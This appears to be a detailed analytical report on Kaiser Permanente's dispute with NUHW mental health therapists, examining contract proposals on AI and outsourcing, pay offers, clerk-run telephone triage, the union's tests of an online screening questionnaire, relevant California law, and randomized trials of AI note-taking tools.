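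Kaiser says the committee is like one it negotiated with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its employees. The two sides agreed on the text, UNAC/UHCP's *AI and Technology* (2025), in August 2025, and it became part of the Alliance unions' contracts in March 2026. The text creates a task force of five union and five management members to discuss technology projects that affect at least two of Kaiser's regions. The task force makes recommendations, and its discussions don't replace local bargaining. Kaiser must also tell the unions about new AI that monitors productivity or performance.

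| | Southern California clause | Alliance agreement | Committee offered in the north |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of technology | "Not intended to replace" therapists | To complement professional judgment | To support clinicians, in Kaiser's description |
| Joint body | Practice committee, at the union's request | Ten members, half from the unions | Kaiser leaders, clinicians and union representatives |
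| Means of influence | Notice, grievances and arbitration | Recommendations, plus notice of monitoring tools | Recommendations |
| Protection against layoffs | Notice and seniority; severance if outsourcing costs jobs | Separate job security agreement | None in the committee proposal |

In its August message, Kaiser said the MIT Sloan School of Management had called the Alliance deal a "landmark agreement." The phrase comes from the executive summary of the study by Kochan and colleagues, who disclose that Claude, an AI model, drafted the summary and that they then edited it. In the body of the study, they conclude that the agreement's preamble "does not establish clear, enforceable guidelines or guardrails." The study is not hostile to Kaiser. Kochan had briefed both sides on AI before the talks, and both could comment on a draft.

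Kaiser's comparison also leaves out job security. The Alliance negotiators said little about it, according to Kochan and colleagues, because a separate agreement already protected their members against layoffs during restructuring or technological change. That protection probably made an advisory task force easier to accept. The northern therapists' old contract only regulates how Kaiser carries out most layoffs. Kaiser offered them a similar committee without comparable protection against layoffs, and asked them to give up their guarantee against layoffs from outsourcing.

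NUHW could still have made a counteroffer, such as a committee with equal numbers, no veto and the southern sentence attached, but according to Kaiser it didn't. Even an advisory committee would have given therapists a regular chance to ask how the online questionnaire works, though they might not have learned much. In the Alliance talks, union members repeatedly asked for a list of the AI tools that Kaiser already used, and managers replied that compiling one might not be feasible.

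### The pay offer

Kaiser has offered the therapists raises of 5 percent on ratification, 4.5 percent in October 2026, and 4 percent in both October 2027 and October 2028, with no back pay. Kaiser gives the total as 17.5 percent, which is the sum of the four raises. Because each raise builds on the one before, pay would end up about 18.7 percent higher (1.05 × 1.045 × 1.04 × 1.04 = 1.187). If therapists lost the October 2026 raise because they had not ratified in time, the compounded increase would fall to about 13.6 percent.

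The Alliance unions got raises totaling 21.5 percent. UFCW Local 400, one of the unions that settled on those terms, lists raises of 6.5 percent in March 2026 and another 6.5 percent that October, followed by 3, 2.5 and 3 percent. With compounding, pay would rise about 23.3 percent on that schedule, compared with about 18.7 percent under the therapists' offer. MyNewsLA reported that changes to pay scales would bring the value of the deal to between 25 and 30 percent for many workers.

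The timing of the raises makes the difference larger. Workers on the UFCW schedule were due about 13.4 percent in raises by the end of October 2026, while the therapists had no new general raise by then.

Kaiser told the therapists in 2025 that its offer would keep them among the highest paid in Northern California. It estimates that a therapist with a master's degree and seven years' experience could earn about $36,000 more a year by October 2028, but that includes the step increases for experience already in the contract. A therapist would need a salary of about $193,000 to gain $36,000 from the general raises alone.

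NUHW has made its own wage proposals, though neither side seems to have published the figures. Kaiser is offering the therapists less than it gave the Alliance while asking them to give up terms that ended a ten-week strike. Employers often pay extra to remove contract terms they dislike.

### Wanting freedom and having a plan

Kaiser's proposals show what it wants to be free to do during the next contract, but not whether it has decided to do any of it. A company would ask for this freedom whether it had already chosen which therapists to replace with AI or had no idea what AI would be able to do in 2028. An internal staffing forecast or a contract with a chatbot company would be much better evidence of its plans, but neither has become public.

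The proposals are more specific about outsourcing than about AI. Kaiser's language lists outside providers as a possible cause of job losses and sets terms for the people affected, while on AI Kaiser has only declined to make a promise. Going by the documents alone, a Kaiser therapist in Oakland has more reason to worry about losing work to a therapist at an outside company, which NUHW says pays less, than about losing it to AI.

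## Therapists' reports of errors in telephone screening

Kaiser's therapists have already lost telephone triage work, mostly to clerks reading from scripts. The most detailed public account of that change is the complaint NUHW (2025) sent to the DMHC on July 17, 2025. The union argued that the new system was illegal and endangered patients. It had made a similar complaint about Southern California that April.

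### From the first call to an appointment

Under the old system, a triage clinician spoke with a caller for 10 to 15 minutes and could then direct the caller to an emergency room, an urgent appointment within 48 hours, or a routine one within 10 business days. Clinicians also referred patients to addiction treatment or outside therapists and told them what to expect next.

Since January 2024, people who call their local Kaiser clinic for mental health care have gone through a central line called One Mental Health. A telephone service representative reads out the scripted questions, usually in less than three minutes, and enters the answers in the patient's medical record. The representative then does one of the following:

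- transfers the caller to a clinician at the Regional Triage Center, if the caller reports thoughts of harming themselves or someone else;
- books an urgent appointment within 48 hours;
- books a routine intake appointment with a therapist within 10 business days;
- refers the caller to the external network, which includes companies such as AbleTo and Two Chairs;
- sends the caller to a health class, to addiction medicine or to a Kaiser treatment program.

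At first, the representatives took calls only from new patients. Kaiser had them start taking calls from returning patients in February 2025 and booking urgent appointments that April.

Some of these routes depend on how ill the caller is. Kaiser intends the external network for patients with mild or moderate symptoms. Its ADAPT program, a course of therapy for depression and anxiety, excludes people at acute risk of suicide. Someone must therefore judge severity before booking, and therapists told the union that no clinician reviews the representatives' choices. Patients who walk into a clinic still see a licensed clinician for triage.

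The change frees up clinicians. NUHW says the line handles thousands of patients a week. At 2,000 calls a week, the old system would have taken roughly 330 to 500 clinician hours, the full working time of about 8 to 12 therapists, not counting time spent writing notes. Kaiser could use those hours to treat patients who are waiting for appointments.

### What the representatives ask

The leaked scripts are the union's strongest evidence about how the system works, because they are Kaiser's own instructions and don't depend on anyone's memory of a call.

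Representatives first ask adults whether they have had thoughts of hurting themselves or someone else, currently or in the last five days. They then ask about anxiety and depression. If callers say that either is a concern, representatives ask further questions from the PHQ-9 about the past two weeks. One version of the adult script also includes a question about hearing voices that tell the caller to hurt someone, which therapists regard as a screen for psychosis.

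Therapists told the union that no evidence supports limiting a question about suicidal thoughts to the past five days. An adult who attempted suicide a week before calling could honestly answer no if the thoughts had since passed. Kaiser's script for children covers a longer period and includes actions as well as thoughts. Representatives ask parents whether a child has hurt themselves in the last two weeks.

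Kaiser could fix this gap in the script by rewriting one question, without bringing back any triage clinicians. But a clinician using the same script could have noticed the gap and asked about earlier attempts, whereas representatives are supposed to read the questions as written.

NUHW also obtained a message in which Mary Pacheco, a manager in Kaiser's Oakland psychiatry department, told staff that representatives could book an urgent appointment for patients who said they were feeling worse or who asked for one. The union took this as proof that representatives decide how urgent a case is. The message is good evidence of that, although giving an urgent appointment to everyone who asks requires little judgment and probably errs on the side of safety. The union's better objection is that a patient who is getting worse may wait up to two days before any clinician checks whether waiting is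 safe.

### The March 2025 case

NUHW members can use an "objection to assignment" form to report unsafe conditions to their managers. On March 13, 2025, the union received one from a therapist who had just seen a new patient for a routine intake appointment. The patient told the therapist about a suicide attempt that had happened about a month earlier. The patient had called Kaiser about a week after the attempt, and the appointment came a couple of weeks after the call. The patient had active suicidal thoughts, so the therapist arranged an involuntary psychiatric hold, and the patient was admitted to a hospital that day.

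The therapist did not mention the telephone script on the form. The union's explanation of the error comes from a follow-up interview with the therapist. According to that account, the representative asked about the last five days, and the patient said no because the attempt had happened earlier, so the representative booked a routine appointment instead of transferring the call to a clinician.

This is a credible report of a serious failure. The therapist wrote it for managers within a day or so of the appointment, four months before the union filed its complaint, and Kaiser could check it against the patient's records. The dates are also consistent with the report, since an attempt a week before the call would fall just outside the five days.

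The cause is less certain than the outcome, because the therapist was not on the call and NUHW does not cite a recording. The question also covered current thoughts, and the union says the patient had persistent thoughts of self-harm from the call onward. The patient may already have had such thoughts and not wanted to tell a stranger about them. If so, asking about a longer period might not have helped. A clinician who asked several questions might have learned more, but the patient might also have answered no to a clinician.

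### More than 70 reports

NUHW told the DMHC that therapists had reported more than 70 examples of bad outcomes from the new system over about six and a half months, starting in January 2025. Some of the reports concerned high-risk patients, while others concerned delays, distressing phone calls or patients who had not learned how Kaiser's system works. The union summarized the kinds of problem but reproduced only the March form, so an outsider can't tell how many of the reports were serious.

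Many of the delays happened because representatives sent patients to the wrong service. A representative would miss a caller's addiction and book an ordinary therapy intake, and the patient would wait up to 10 business days to meet a therapist, who then referred them to addiction medicine. Representatives also sent people with severe symptoms to outside companies, which sent them back to Kaiser. Therapists doing intakes said they were seeing more patients than ever with eating disorders, psychosis and other conditions that needed specialist care from the start.

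Representatives introduce themselves as a "Mental Health Representative," and therapists said many callers assume they are talking to a therapist. Some calls become distressing because the caller begins describing abuse or grief to someone who has no training in how to respond and is supposed to finish in a few minutes.

Seventy reports is a small number compared with the volume of calls. Even if "thousands" of patients a week means only 2,000, the line took about 56,000 calls in that period, or 800 for every report. The real rate of errors is almost certainly higher, because therapists have to take the time to report a case and never meet the patients who gave up after a bad call. The union called the 70 examples a snapshot.

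The therapists' reports also lack a baseline. NUHW has not published a count of errors from 2023, when licensed clinicians answered the phones. Those clinicians must have made some, and the DMHC found many problems with Kaiser's intake that year. The reports show that the new system makes mistakes and how some of them happen, but they can't show that mistakes have become more common.

Therapists who have worked under both systems report errors in telephone screening. Ilana Marcucci-Morris told CalMatters that she typically sees patients about two weeks after triage and that their symptoms have become significantly more severe (*Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients*, 2026). But she no longer does triage, so she may be comparing two different groups of patients. She blamed "the app, AI, an algorithm, or an unlicensed telephone operator," which suggests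 that she often can't tell how a patient reached her.

Harimandir Khalsa, who still does triage in Walnut Creek, told Romeo that on a typical day up to a third of her almost two dozen calls come from people who have struggled to get appropriate care. She has also seen delays of weeks, and cases in which the new system missed self-harm or an earlier suicide attempt. Her experience is direct evidence that the system is failing some patients. The proportion is harder to interpret, because representatives now handle many of the straightforward callers who once reached triage clinicians. Frustrated patients would therefore make up a larger share of her calls even if their total number had not changed.

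In the same article, Melissa Stevens, a psychologist in a chronic-pain program who refers patients to psychiatry within Kaiser, said some of them never heard back or ended up in group classes when they needed more care. She said she could fix this only by phoning a human. She blamed an AI-powered triage system, but the article does not identify the software or establish that any AI was involved, and her account may not concern the telephone line. Romeo wrote for Capital & Main, a nonprofit news outlet that discloses financial support from NUHW and CNA. The union's critics were probably harder for the outlet to find than its supporters, though the funding is no reason to think the therapists were misquoted.

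### What the law lets a clerk do

California requires health plans to offer telephone triage at all hours and to connect callers with a qualified health professional within 30 minutes. The rule at the center of the complaint, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 221* (2021), lets unlicensed staff question callers but bars them from using the answers to assess callers or decide when callers need to see a clinician.

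Representatives may therefore legally read from a script and transfer callers to a clinician if they report suicidal thoughts. Booking an appointment 10 business days away for a caller who denies having such thoughts is harder to describe as scheduling, because the caller's answer has helped determine how soon they see a professional. Sending a caller to a program for mild depression is harder still to describe that way.

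Kaiser could argue that its representatives make no decisions themselves because they follow instructions that clinicians wrote. The statute has no explicit exception for this, and its history seems to weaken the argument. The ban dates from a 2003 law that Kaiser opposed. According to California Healthline's *Concerns About Kaiser Call Centers Prompt California Investigation*, the law was meant to stop health plans from using semi-automated systems that let nonmedical staff make decisions affecting access to care.

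The DMHC had already investigated Kaiser's general call centers in 2009, after a nurse complained that staff were mishandling calls. Investigators interviewed three senior representatives, listened to nine calls and reviewed Kaiser's manuals. They concluded that representatives were not giving medical advice, though they had "some level of concern" that representatives could choose which script to use. The department did not examine whether Kaiser was breaking the 2003 law, according to California Healthline's *State Report Gives Kaiser Call Centers Green Light to Continue*. The 2009 decision therefore helps Kaiser's legal position less than it might seem to.

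Ropes & Gray (2009), a law firm that summarized the department's report for its clients, listed several safeguards that the department considered important. Physicians and nurses wrote the scripts and updated them regularly. Managers audited calls, and registered nurses worked at every center. Representatives had no quotas and had to tell each caller that they were unlicensed. If representatives on the mental health line now give only the title that therapists describe, Kaiser has dropped that last safeguard. Kaiser doesn't appear to have said who wrote the mental health scripts or how often anyone audits the calls.

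The 2009 report also weakens a comparison the union favors. Sophia Mendoza, NUHW's president, said in the union's *Kaiser Permanente patients seeking mental health care throughout California are being triaged* that Kaiser directs a patient with a sore throat to a nurse but one with severe depression to a telephone representative. In 2009, at least, people calling about physical symptoms also reached an unlicensed representative first. It would be fairer to compare how easily each caller can get past the representative to a nurse or therapist.

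### Kaiser's reply and the regulator's silence

Kaiser told KQED that its clerical staff know how to escalate an emergency, which covers callers who are obviously in danger. If the union's account is right, this would not have helped the patient in March 2025, because the representative heard nothing to escalate.

In August 2026 a Kaiser spokesperson, Kathleen Chambers, told Romeo that "clinical assessments, triage and treatment decisions are made by licensed clinicians." This is hard to reconcile with the scripts unless Kaiser uses "triage" only for what happens after a transfer. Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, agreed with the union that a licensed professional must decide what level of care a patient needs.

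According to Romeo, NUHW quoted written materials in which Kaiser says "built-in logic and algorithm" gauge how distressed someone is before call-center agents book any care. If that describes the telephone line, the representative may be following software that has already sorted the caller. Kaiser could then say that its clerks exercise no judgment, but state law defines triage as an assessment through communication with a qualified health professional, and neither a clerk nor a set of rules is one. The quoted phrase doesn't imply machine learning and could describe ordinary branching questions.

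In February 2025, five months before the complaint, the DMHC found that Kaiser had not shown that it adequately oversaw screening for suicide risk. The department's report, which NUHW quotes, says that professional standards require clinicians to screen for this risk "during triage, intake, and as indicated thereafter." The quoted passage does not mention the telephone representatives, but its reference to clinicians supports the union's case.

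The DMHC does not appear to have announced a decision on the July 2025 complaint. A year later, NUHW called the practices "still unaddressed." The DMHC told CalMatters that the details of its investigation into the later complaint, about the online questionnaire, are confidential. It could also be examining the telephone line without saying so.

An investigation could establish whether screening errors have become more common, which the therapists' reports can't. Because representatives enter callers' answers in the medical record, Kaiser should be able to calculate what share of the people it booked for a routine intake needed an emergency room or a psychiatric hospital before the appointment. It could compare that share with the one for 2023, when clinicians took the calls, after allowing for any change in who was calling. Neither Kaiser nor the DMHC seems to have published such a comparison.

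## The union's test of the online questionnaire

Ilana Marcucci-Morris told NPR that an operator reading a script, "or, an E-visit," had replaced the old triage call with a clinician. NUHW had to rely mostly on therapists' reports to learn how the operators were doing, but it could examine the E-Visit, Kaiser's online questionnaire, more directly because members can log in and fill it out. Between April 23 and June 8, 2026, members completed it four times with different answers and took screenshots. The National Union of Healthcare Workers (2026) sent the results to the DMHC and the U.S. Department of Labor on July 20, in a complaint about what it called a "fully autonomous" triage system.

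### From a menu to a recommendation

According to the union, Kaiser introduced the E-Visit for anxiety and depression in late 2023, shortly before it changed telephone triage. A patient logs in to Kaiser's website and chooses from a list of symptoms, where "Anxiety and Depression" appears just below "Acne."

On the next page, Kaiser tells patients that the E-Visit is only for non-urgent concerns and that in an emergency they should call 911 or go to a hospital. It tells patients who have thoughts of harming themselves, extreme changes in mood or symptoms of psychosis to call their local mental health clinic. NUHW objects that people with psychosis may not recognize their symptoms. Patients then confirm that they are in Northern California and are not already seeing a therapist or psychiatrist.

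The questionnaire has up to fifteen questions on three pages. Each asks how often a problem has bothered the patient over the past two weeks, with four possible answers from "not at all" to "nearly every day." The first page has two questions about depression (low mood and loss of interest) and two about anxiety (nervousness and uncontrollable worry). The second has six more about depression, covering sleep, energy, appetite, self-blame, concentration, and unusual slowness or restlessness. The third has five more about anxiety. A recommendation appears within seconds.

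Patients who report very mild symptoms on the first page never see the other two. This probably explains why the app that Jess Metzinger, a striking therapist, demonstrated to KTVU in March asked only four questions. The four questions on the first page are the PHQ-4, a standard short screen that clinicians often use to decide whether a patient should fill out the longer questionnaires. Metzinger called them "yes or no questions," which isn't quite right, but some patients do get a recommendation after answering only four.

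### The question Kaiser left out

The anxiety questions are the complete GAD-7. The depression questions are the PHQ-9 without its ninth question, which asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. NUHW noted that one question was missing but did not say which; it was identified here by comparison with the standard PHQ-9.

Researchers often use the PHQ-8, an eight-question version that omits the question about suicidal thoughts, in surveys where nobody could help a person who reported them. Kaiser may have had a similar concern about a website that patients can use in the middle of the night. But this concern is less persuasive coming from a health care organization, which has clinicians who could respond.

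The union says Kaiser's telephone representatives ask every adult caller about suicidal thoughts, but the website apparently doesn't include this question. Kaiser relies on warnings there instead. A warning works only if patients read it, recognize themselves in it, and leave the website to call, whereas every patient would have to answer a question.

NUHW exaggerates when it says the DMHC cited Kaiser for "this precise violation" in February 2025. The department's finding was about oversight in general, not the website. One of the department's footnotes is more helpful to the union. It notes that the Joint Commission, which accredits health care organizations, requires behavioral health providers to screen for suicide risk with a validated tool, such as the PHQ-9. The PHQ-9 doesn't cover suicide if its ninth question is left out.

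Kaiser Foundation Health Plan told the DMHC in its *April 28, 2026 Quarterly Report for Q4 2025* (2026) that it was expanding its audits of suicide risk assessment and expected to finish that work by the end of June. The report lists "self-guided e-booking" of first appointments among Kaiser's improvements but doesn't mention the E-Visit.

### How the scores work

Each answer is worth 0 points for "not at all," 1 for "several days," 2 for "more than half the days" or 3 for "nearly every day." The maximum score is 27 for the nine questions of the full PHQ-9, 24 for Kaiser's eight questions and 21 for the seven questions of the GAD-7.

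On the PHQ-9, mild depression starts at 5 points, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20. On the GAD-7, mild anxiety starts at 5, moderate at 10 and severe at 15. Scores below 5 are minimal on both.

A depression score of 9 is therefore in the mild band, and a score of 10 is in the moderate band. Changing a single answer about sleep from "several days" to "more than half the days" can move a patient from mild to moderate. A patient who scores 9 on Kaiser's version, which omits the question about death and self-harm, would score 10 on the full PHQ-9 if they answered "several days" to that question. NUHW argues that such cutoffs are useful for deciding whom to examine further but should not determine a patient's care by themselves.

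### The four test runs

| Date in 2026 | Depression score | Anxiety score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 23 | 14 (moderate) | 13 (moderate) | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| June 1 | 7 (mild) | 7 (mild) | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| June 5 | 24 (severe) | 21 (severe) | Virtual therapy with Two Chairs, or therapy with Kaiser |
| June 8 | 1 (minimal) | 1 (minimal) | Stress-management support, self-care apps or health classes, with the option of contacting a local clinic |

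The mild and moderate runs produced the same recommendation, so the E-Visit may not use the cutoff between 9 and 10. The tool seems to sort patients into at least three groups, with one boundary between the minimal and mild runs and another between the moderate and severe runs. Four runs are too few to locate these boundaries exactly. They also can't show whether depression or anxiety counts for more, because the two scores rose and fell together.

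The severe run is the most informative because the person answered "nearly every day" to all fifteen questions, which produces the highest possible scores. The E-Visit still offered only links for booking a first appointment, with no indication of how soon it would be. NUHW worries that such a patient might need an emergency room or an appointment within 48 hours. A maximum score isn't necessarily an emergency, and the union doesn't describe where the links led, so they may have offered urgent appointments. But a triage clinician who heard those answers would have asked more questions before choosing an appointment.

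In the mild and moderate runs, the questionnaire offered therapy only from Meru Health, an outside company. Romeo describes its service as a 12-week program with videos and activities in an app and up to four video sessions with a licensed therapist. Marcucci-Morris told Romeo that some of her patients finished the program more depressed than when they started. She presumably sees few of the patients who got better, because they have less reason to come back.

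These two runs also seem to conflict with a promise Kaiser made to the DMHC, which NUHW's complaint doesn't mention. According to Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, its correction plan includes confirming that decisions to send members to outside providers are not "based solely on determinations around acuity," meaning how ill the patient is. According to the E-Visit, its recommendations are based on the patient's responses, and nearly all the questions are about symptoms. Kaiser could answer that the tool also uses the patient's medical record, or that patients who want a Kaiser therapist can call.

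NUHW writes that the person with minimal symptoms "was denied therapy." That claim is too strong, because the recommendation included contacting the local clinic. Kaiser may therefore have fixed the missing contact information at issue in its February settlement with the US Department of Labor.

Ending the questionnaire after one page is more worrying. The person in the June 8 run had scored one depression point when the E-Visit stopped. A patient with the same first-page answers could in theory have scored 18 more on the second page, for a total of 19, one point below the severe range. This would be rare, because people with that many symptoms usually also report low mood or loss of interest, and a diagnosis of major depression requires at least one of those two symptoms. But Marcucci-Morris told CalMatters that people with depression commonly minimize their symptoms. A patient who minimized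 them on the first page would not see the questions about sleep, appetite or feeling like a failure.

### Did anyone read the answers?

The Kaiser Permanente Division of Research wrote in *Simple online e-visits growing in use among Kaiser Permanente patients* that a health care professional reviews a patient's E-Visit answers and that the patient gets a secure message within four hours. Kaiser Permanente (2026) repeated this in January.

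NUHW's screenshots of the mental health E-Visit show that no clinician chooses the first recommendation. The union says the timestamps show it arriving almost instantly, and no clinician could read fifteen answers and choose a treatment in a few seconds.

Kaiser's description may not have been about mental health, though. The article reported on a study of E-Visits for urinary tract infections, allergies, acne and travel advice. Kaiser offers E-Visits for about 30 concerns, and they may not all work the same way. During the pandemic, Kaiser told members they would "immediately receive personalized self-care advice" from an E-Visit, and a clinician would follow up if they needed a prescription. The more recent description was at best incomplete, but it is weak evidence that Kaiser meant to mislead mental health patients.

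A clinician might also read the answers later. Kaiser tells patients that the questionnaire provides information "to your doctor" and becomes part of their medical record. The person who reported the worst possible symptoms on June 5 would know whether anyone from Kaiser called or wrote afterward, but NUHW didn't report this in its complaint, which it filed more than six weeks later. The omission is odd, because if Kaiser had ignored those answers the whole time, that would have been the most damaging finding in the complaint.

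The test also can't show whether the E-Visit uses machine learning, because simple addition and a few cutoffs could produce all four results. Kaiser spokesperson Kathleen Chambers told Romeo that the matter behind the February settlement did not involve AI. That settlement included some E-Visit users, so if Chambers was right, the tool was probably conventional software for at least part of the period the settlement covered, which ended in September 2024.

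The test also doesn't show how often the E-Visit recommends the wrong care. The testers seem to have chosen their answers to fit the severity bands, so there was no real illness to compare with the recommendation. Kaiser could investigate this with its own records. For the four concerns in its study, it measured the percentage of patients who needed more care within seven days of an E-Visit. The results ranged from 0.1 percent for travel advice to 6.5 percent for allergies. Kaiser doesn't appear to have published anything similar for anxiety and depression.

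Kristine Lee, an executive at Kaiser's medical group, said in the Kaiser Permanente Division of Research article that an E-Visit should not add "another touch point with a patient without resolving their concern." In the union's tests, the E-Visit for depression ended with links, while an E-Visit for acne can end with a prescription.

### Between two laws

California has one law about who may do triage and another about software that health plans use to decide on care. The E-Visit is software that does something like triage, so neither law clearly covers it.

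The union cited the same triage law against the telephone representatives in 2025. The law's ban applies to an "unlicensed staff person," and NUHW argues that if an assessment by a clerk is illegal, an automated one plainly is too. That is a reasonable reading of the law's purpose, but a website is not a staff person, and the rules are mostly about telephone calls.

*California SB 1120* (2024), the software law, applies to algorithms of any kind, so the union doesn't have to prove that the E-Visit uses AI. Kaiser's article on E-Visits refers to their "algorithms." The law bars these tools from replacing a provider's decision, from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, and from harming patients directly or indirectly. Only a licensed professional may decide what is medically necessary, and must consider the patient's history and circumstances first.

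But these limits apply only to utilization review and utilization management, in which a health plan checks whether requested care is medically necessary. A typical case is a doctor asking an insurer to approve a scan. When a patient fills out an E-Visit, no doctor has requested care, and Kaiser could argue that the tool only helps the patient find a place to start. NUHW argues that members need a referral from Kaiser to get covered therapy, so a tool that issues referrals determines who gets care.

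The law's wording gives each side some support. The part on algorithms applies to reviews of "requests for covered health care services" and doesn't specify who must make the request, which helps the union. But it also requires the licensed professional to consider "the requesting provider's recommendation," which suggests that legislators had doctors' requests in mind. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), which gives guidance on a parallel law for other insurers, doesn't address questionnaires that patients fill out themselves.

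NUHW may have a better argument in a third law, which requires health plans to use specified criteria to decide what level of mental health care a patient needs. For adults, these include the LOCUS system, which covers risk of harm, daily functioning, other illnesses, past treatment and support at home. The PHQ-9 and GAD-7 mainly measure symptoms. If choosing between a self-care app and a therapist is a decision about the level of care, the E-Visit uses the wrong criteria, regardless of the technology it uses. Kaiser could say the clinician at the first appointment makes that decision, but a patient who follows a recommendation to use an app may never have that appointment.

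The union also accuses Kaiser of practicing psychology, social work and counseling without a license, because state law treats assessment as part of several of these professions. This argument seems less likely to succeed in this complaint, because separate licensing boards normally enforce those rules and NUHW addressed the complaint to two agencies that oversee health plans.

AB 1979, a bill pending in August 2026, would ban clinical decisions based solely on AI output, according to Romeo. Whether it would cover the E-Visit could depend on whether adding up a patient's answers counts as AI.

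### Kaiser's reply and the investigation

Kaiser said that therapists and NUHW representatives had given input on the E-Visit, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Kaiser faces complaint over automated behavioral health triage system*. This is plausible because the 2022 contract created a joint committee on patient intake about a year before the tool appeared. Kaiser didn't say whether those representatives saw the final questions or knew that no clinician would review the answers first. Their involvement would embarrass the union but would not make the tool legal.

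NUHW's president, Sophia Mendoza, told Becker's Behavioral Health that the E-Visit replaces therapists' judgment "whether or not it technically employs AI." Her statement is more careful than much of what the union said during the strike and fits the evidence better.

Kaiser also repeated that patients don't have to use the E-Visit. In its complaint, NUHW first claims that the system "requires" patients to fill out the questionnaire, but in the next sentence it says that Kaiser encourages them to, which is closer to Kaiser's account. If the DMHC decides that telephone representatives are doing illegal triage, Kaiser will find it harder to defend the website by pointing to the phone number on every screen.

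Kaiser says licensed professionals make all clinical decisions, but it warns E-Visit patients on its website that "treatment decisions are based on your answers." The warning may be standard text for every E-Visit, including those a doctor reads. Still, a patient who sees it and gets a recommendation seconds later could reasonably conclude that the website made the decision.

As of early December 2026, the DMHC does not appear to have announced a finding from its investigation, and the Labor Department does not appear to have responded publicly.

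The California Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC) may already have useful evidence in its files. Its *Newly Enacted Statutes Impacting Health Plans* (2024) ordered health plans to explain by March 21, 2025, how they would comply with SB 1120 and other new laws, and to give reasons if they thought a law did not apply to them. Kaiser's answer could show whether it told the department about the E-Visit 16 months before the union did. If SB 1120 covers the tool, the department also has the right to inspect the software, which would settle whether it contains AI.

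## Published studies of AI note-taking and automated mental health screening

The union tested the online questionnaire only four times, and the reports of errors in telephone screening came from therapists in a dispute with their employer. Outside research is more neutral but less direct. Researchers have studied the PHQ-9 for 25 years and since 2025 have published randomized trials of AI note-taking, including one of Abridge, the product Kaiser uses. Such studies can show whether a kind of tool saves time or sorts patients well, but not whether Kaiser's version is safe or how Kaiser will use any time saved.

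### Recording therapy sessions

Clinicians who use Abridge must get a patient's consent. But several told American Community Media, in a report The Markup published in June 2026, that the consent process doesn't explain where recordings go or who has access to them. The clinicians couldn't explain this to patients themselves because Kaiser hadn't told them. Marcucci-Morris, who doesn't use the tool, summed up the answer her bargaining committee got as "We are compliant. That's it."

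Kaiser's public statements about the recordings don't quite agree. It told American Community Media that it keeps them for no more than 14 days. Asked by a reporter for Proof News' *Why AI Scribes, Widely Embraced By Doctors, Spook Therapists*, Kaiser spokesperson Vincent Staupe would say only "a limited period." *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation*, an article by Greene on a Permanente website, says the audio "is not maintained." All three could be true if Greene meant that Kaiser eventually deletes it. Fourteen days is fairly strict compared with the 30 that UCSF Health, a San Francisco hospital system, allows itself. Kaiser could probably have avoided some of the suspicion by telling its therapists about the 14-day limit.

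Therapists have more reason than most clinicians to worry about leaked records. Nicole Alvarez, a policy analyst at the Center for American Progress, told American Community Media that mental health records can hurt people in custody disputes, immigration cases and applications for security clearance. Abridge's privacy policy lets the company use conversations to develop products after removing identifying details, according to Proof News, but Kaiser says Abridge does not train AI models on Kaiser patients' data.

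Ligia Pacheco, a Kaiser social worker in Southern California, said that at her own medical appointment the doctor told her the tool would be on instead of asking for her consent. She objected and the doctor stopped the recording, but she sensed some discomfort and later changed doctors. Marcucci-Morris thinks the usual explanation, that the tool gives doctors more time with their families, makes patients feel guilty about refusing.

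Kaiser's therapists disagree about how useful Abridge is. Lisa Whelan, a social worker in a San Jose pain clinic, called its draft notes "pretty darn good," although she wants Kaiser to destroy each recording once she has finished the note. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist in Oakland, found it "not super useful," according to *Trump and Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards for AI Healthcare Tools* (Tahir, 2026). Jess Metzinger asked Proof News whether saving five minutes of her time was worth the risk of a data breach. The trials suggest that AI note-taking saves doctors less than five minutes per appointment.

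### Randomized trials with doctors

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 UCLA physicians in 14 specialties to use Nabla, Microsoft's DAX, or their usual way of writing notes. After two months, doctors with Nabla spent 41 seconds less on each note and the comparison group spent 18 seconds less, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Nabla therefore saved about 23 seconds on a note that used to take four and a half minutes. DAX made no significant difference. Doctors given either product used it in only about 30 percent of their visits, so it may have saved more time per note in those visits.

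The trial of Abridge was smaller and had better results. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) studied 48 physicians, 13 physician assistants and 5 nurse practitioners at the University of Wisconsin's health system. The researchers randomly assigned them to get the software in week 1, week 7 or week 13, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. Abridge cut the time they spent on notes by about 21 minutes a day. It also appeared to cut their work outside office hours by half an hour, but this reduction fell to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the most extreme 3 percent of readings.

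Burnout improved in both trials. UCLA doctors with either tool scored about 7 percent better than the comparison group. In Wisconsin, burnout scores fell by 20 percent, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials, and the share of practitioners with high work exhaustion dropped from 56 to 35 percent. Participants knew whether they had the software, so some of the improvement may have come from expecting it to help. The Wisconsin trial also took only people willing to use the tool, so a therapist who turns to Abridge because a manager has complained about late notes may not get the same relief.

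Both trials found errors in the notes. UCLA doctors said clinically significant mistakes occurred "occasionally," most often omissions or wrong pronouns, and they reported one mild safety problem. The Wisconsin team's sample of nearly 8,000 notes averaged 4.4 out of 5 for accuracy. Afshar and Baumann warned that the vendor can change the software without notice, so a hospital can't assume it works the same in week 15 as in week 2.

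No psychotherapists took part in the Wisconsin trial, and the UCLA trial enrolled only physicians. A therapy session usually lasts close to an hour, and the therapist may write only a few sentences about it, so an AI note-taker may save therapists less typing than it saves other clinicians while recording much more conversation.

Studies without random assignment have mostly found modest savings too. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a study that compared more than 1,800 users with 6,770 other clinicians at the same institutions. Users spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation and saw half a patient more per week. The researchers doubted that such a small saving could explain the drop in burnout found in earlier studies. One of those studies, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional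 Burnout*, reported that burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent among 263 clinicians after a month, but it had no control group.

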